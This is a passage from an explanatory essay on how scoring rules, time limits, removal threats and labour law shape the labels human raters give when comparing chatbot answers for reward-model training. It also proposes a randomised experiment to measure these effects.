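The first two columns assume that Ben answers honestly. If he doesn't, peer prediction can fail badly. Two honest raters would earn $8.15 each on average, while two who always say "short" without reading anything would earn $9.52. The rule in the last row, based on a 2013 proposal by Dasgupta and Ghosh, removes this reward by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. The client would add the resulting amount to a basic fee so that nobody would owe money.

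Raters can also defeat the last rule if they share a less obvious shortcut. Suppose two raters both pick whichever answer has bullet points, which is the shorter answer in half of the pairs. They match on every pair they share but only half the time across different pairs, so they average $5, compared with 45 cents for two honest raters. Raters can develop this habit without coordinating if everyone has noticed that reviewers like bullet points.

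Peer prediction also requires the client to know the 90% and 60% figures, which it rarely would. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, gets round this by asking raters for a prediction as well as an answer. Each answer earns

ln(share of raters who gave it / average share that raters predicted)

Suppose Ana and Ben are now two of 1,000 raters, and the pair is of the second kind, so 40% choose the long answer. Raters who prefer it predict that 34% will choose it, and the rest predict 22%. The average prediction (a geometric mean) is about 26%, so the long answer is more common than predicted and scores 0.42, while the short one scores −0.20. On a pair of the first kind, the long answer would score −0.83 and the short one 0.16. Ana doesn't know which kind she has, but weighting the scores by how likely she thinks each kind is, she expects 0.17 if she answers honestly and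 −0.12 if she lies. Ben, who prefers the short answer, expects 0.02 if he answers honestly and −0.33 if he lies.

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. If the client weights both parts equally, the group's scores always add up to zero. Raters who all agreed to answer "short" every time, and to predict that everyone would do the same, would therefore score as well on average as an honest group without reading the responses. The method also needs many raters per pair who start from the same beliefs about how tastes are distributed, but most preference datasets have one label per pair.

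The truth serum was one of the two methods that worked best in the 2011 content analysis experiment, so it can improve some kinds of labelling. It may have worked because people thought harder, not because they understood that honesty paid. In the example, telling the truth under peer prediction earns Ana only 15 cents more than lying, and she would have to take the client's word for that. If she believes other raters are reporting what reviewers like, she is better off doing the same. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites such rules as earlier work but bases its own contracts on expert and self-consistency checks.

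### Skips, ties and paid time

Some distortions can be fixed more simply, by not asking raters for judgements they can't make. In the earlier example of two medicines, letting the nine raters without medical knowledge skip the pair changed the reward gap from −0.2 to 2.2. A skip button will work only if raters aren't penalised for using it, so the client should pay for the time they spend reading before they skip. Some raters will then skip whatever looks tiring. Asking for a reason and sending the pair to someone else makes this easier to spot, but doesn't help with raters who wrongly believe they know the subject.

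Sending specialised prompts straight to specialists avoids that problem but costs more. If a doctor charges $180 an hour, a general rater charges $12, and each pair takes five minutes, a label costs $15 from a doctor and $1 from a general rater. Labelling 1,000 pairs would cost $15,000 if doctors did all of them, and $2,400 if they did only the 100 medical pairs. A client could also split the question, asking the doctor which answer is safer and a patient which is clearer. The client would then have to decide openly how much safety and clarity each count, instead of leaving that to each rater.

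A tie button deals with forced choices, and developers don't have to throw the ties away. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Rao and Kupper, from 1967, adds a threshold t that a difference has to overcome before a rater picks a side:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − g))

P(B chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(t + g))

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. For the 100 comparisons in which 15 raters wanted a friendly greeting, five didn't and 80 saw no difference, the reward gap is 0.6 and the threshold is 2.3. The gap alone would suggest that a greeting matters somewhat, but it is well below the threshold, which means most people don't care about a gap of that size.

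But "no difference" is also the easiest button for someone who hasn't read the answers. Gold questions with a clear winner can catch such raters. The winner should depend only on faults the client could point to if a rater complained, such as a broken link, a wrong sum or an ignored instruction. If a careful rater gets 97% of such questions right, they will almost certainly pass a 20-question test with a pass mark of 15, whatever their taste in tone. Someone flipping a coin has about a 2% chance of passing. If the client chooses gold answers based on tone, the test also removes careful raters.

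Paying raters for their time removes the penalty for checking a doubtful claim. Under the ten-minute limit described earlier, four minutes of checking cost a rater $5.60 in lost time and fees. If the client pays for those minutes at the same rate, the rater earns $1.60 for them. Some raters will work slowly on purpose, so the client probably needs to cap paid time, with the cap high enough that honest checking seldom reaches it. The client would still need to check the labels for carelessness.

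### Keeping disagreement in the data

When careful raters disagree, a client can record who chose what instead of removing the minority or averaging all the labels. This requires a stable code for each rater, which many datasets lack. The idea comes partly from jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. They trained a model to predict how each person would label an item, and the developer then chose a "jury" by deciding whose predicted labels should count and in what proportion. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite jury learning as a way to keep dissenting views that a majority vote would erase. They also cite Davani and colleagues, who found that models that preserve individual perspectives can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks, though the tasks studied did not include preference labelling.

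The same approach can be applied to the raters who like warm or plain answers. Pooling their labels gives a 65% share for the warmer answer and a reward gap of 0.62, which describes neither group. Separate models would give a gap of 1.39 for those who like warmth and −0.85 for those who like plainness. If the client later learned that its users were evenly divided, it could reweight the groups without collecting new labels, which would give a share of 55% and a gap of 0.2. It could also let each user choose a style.

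Modelling individual raters takes a lot of data from each one. It takes about 60 labels on pairs that differ in warmth to estimate, within 10 percentage points, how often someone chooses the warmer answer. Each other feature requires additional labels. On a project where 20 people produce most of the labels, the model would fit those 20 well and the rest poorly. Long records of one person's choices can also identify that person, so a client may be reluctant to publish the records.

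Recording disagreement among raters doesn't help if the rules have already suppressed it. If raters who prefer plain answers choose warm ones to protect their scores, the database will overstate how many raters prefer warm answers. The client still needs gold questions or repeated pairs to distinguish raters who choose at random from those with no strong preferences, because their labels will look alike.

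### Reasons and appeals

Disagreeing honestly would be less risky for raters if they received clear reasons for bans and had a working way to appeal. In the Venezuelan example, if appeals quickly reversed half of the bans, the average cost of a mismatch would fall from $5.20 to about $2.60.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires both. Platforms must tell workers which of their actions an automated system monitors or evaluates, for what purpose, and who receives the data. If such a system helps decide on tasks, pay or accounts, the platform must also disclose the main factors, their relative importance and the grounds for suspending someone or refusing to pay. Platforms must give workers this information by their first working day and again before any change that affects their work. Workers also have the right to take their ratings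 to another platform.

A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If an automated system made or supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must reverse it within two weeks of making it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

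The directive probably covers many preference raters in Europe. Its introduction mentions microwork and crowdwork platforms, which hand out small online tasks "such as tagging". The rules on monitoring and suspension protect self-employed people as well as employees, and people hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those hired directly. The rules apply wherever the company is based, as long as the work is done in the EU. Outlier's European contributors would seem to be covered if the platform uses automated systems to monitor them or to decide what work they get. A rater in Nairobi or Caracas would not be covered, even if the chatbot serves European users.

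Disclosure could make one distortion worse, because a rater who learns that agreement with reviewers matters most for getting more work has a stronger reason to guess what reviewers like. The directive also bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. This protection is sensible, but it prevents platforms from using such monitoring to test whether stress changes raters' choices. Researchers would probably have to rely on voluntary surveys or workload records.

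European raters also have to wait for national laws, because a directive binds governments and generally gives workers no direct claim against a private company. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws that covered part of what the directive requires.

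Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), published just before the deadline, counted eight countries without a draft law, including Germany. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the German government was considering whether to make platforms employ workers directly instead of through subcontractors. That could affect raters more than the rules on algorithms do, because so many raters work through intermediaries. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but this is slow. Germany's €34 million fine for its late whistleblower law came in 2025, more than three years after that law's deadline.

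Data protection law offers some raters outside Europe another way to get information. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how moderators in Kenya and Nigeria, as part of the study, asked their employers for their personal data and obtained contracts and confidentiality agreements they had signed but never received. They used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the researchers argue applies wherever the worker lives if the employer moves personal data into or out of the EU. Companies normally have a month to reply. The study covered only four cases, none involving preference raters, and the replies varied in content. A rater might use the same kind of request to see an accuracy score, but it wouldn't give them a way to appeal the score.

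### What researchers disclose

Readers of a study also need to know the conditions under which people produced its labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers stated how they recruited people, and for 86.0% they stated the number of items labelled. They released the guidelines for only 34.1% and described any training for 18.7%, and they often left out pay. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output disclosed less than those that used people to build a dataset.

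The survey covers all kinds of annotation, so the figures for preference labels could differ. A language model extracted the details from the papers, and it matched the researchers' agreed answers on a test set about as well as two researchers matched each other. Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", so the rates may be higher than in the field as a whole. Researchers who didn't report training or pay may still have trained their annotators or paid them well.

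Asking authors to disclose more may not be enough. A major group of conferences introduced a checklist covering annotation in 2022, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement. Reporting was already improving before the checklist and improved more slowly afterwards. They recommend that every paper state how it recruited, trained and paid its annotators and how it controlled quality. For preference labels, it would also help to state the time limit, whether raters could skip or declare a tie, what score they had to maintain, and how many were removed. Clients already have this information and could publish it without revealing the labels.

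### A randomised test

Disclosure would show which rules were in force, but measuring their effect on the labels would require an experiment. A researcher could randomly assign raters to different rules and give every group the same pairs. Scoring, time limits and removal can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. With 100 raters in each group and 100 labels from each rater, every group could label 10,000 pairs once. At $1 a label, the 80,000 labels would cost $80,000.

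Raters in the scored groups would see how often they agreed with a reviewer and earn a bonus for agreeing. Raters with a time limit would have, say, five minutes per pair and no pay for extra time, while the others would be paid for the time they took. In the groups with removal, the researcher would warn raters that the 10% who agreed least with the reviewer would be replaced halfway through, and would then recruit their replacements from the same source. The other groups would keep all their raters, but the researcher would still record their agreement.

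These records would help separate the two effects of removal. The researcher could take a group where nobody had to leave, delete the second-half labels of the lowest tenth of raters afterwards, and see how much the results changed. This would measure the effect of losing those raters without any threat. If the groups that faced real removal differed by more than this, the rest would come from the threat or from the replacements.

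A test of this size should detect fairly small shifts. To measure the effect of scoring, the researcher would compare the four scored groups with the four unscored ones, with 40,000 labels on each side. Labels from the same rater resemble one another. If their correlation is 0.05, the design effect is about 6, so each side has the equivalent of about 6,700 independent labels. The margin of error on the difference in how often raters chose the longer answer would then be about 1.7 percentage points, enough to detect a shift of 3 points. Testing whether scoring does more harm under a time limit would take about four times as many raters to detect an effect of the same size.

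The researcher would then train several reward models of the same design on each group's labels, because models trained on identical labels can differ by chance. Held-back labels from the same group would share its bias, so the test should use new pairs of answers that match in content but differ in length, confidence or warmth. If models from the scored groups gave the longer answer 0.4 more reward than the shorter one, and models from the unscored groups gave it 0.2 more, scoring would have doubled the extra reward for length. The researcher could then compare both sets of models with the choices of unhurried, unscored raters to see which was closer to people's own preferences, and with the written guidelines to see which was closer to the client's.

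People recruited for a few weeks' work might fear removal less than raters who depend on a platform for most of their income, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of the threat. A platform could run a more realistic version by relaxing its rules for a random group of its existing raters, who have real accounts to lose. Nobody would face harsher treatment than before.
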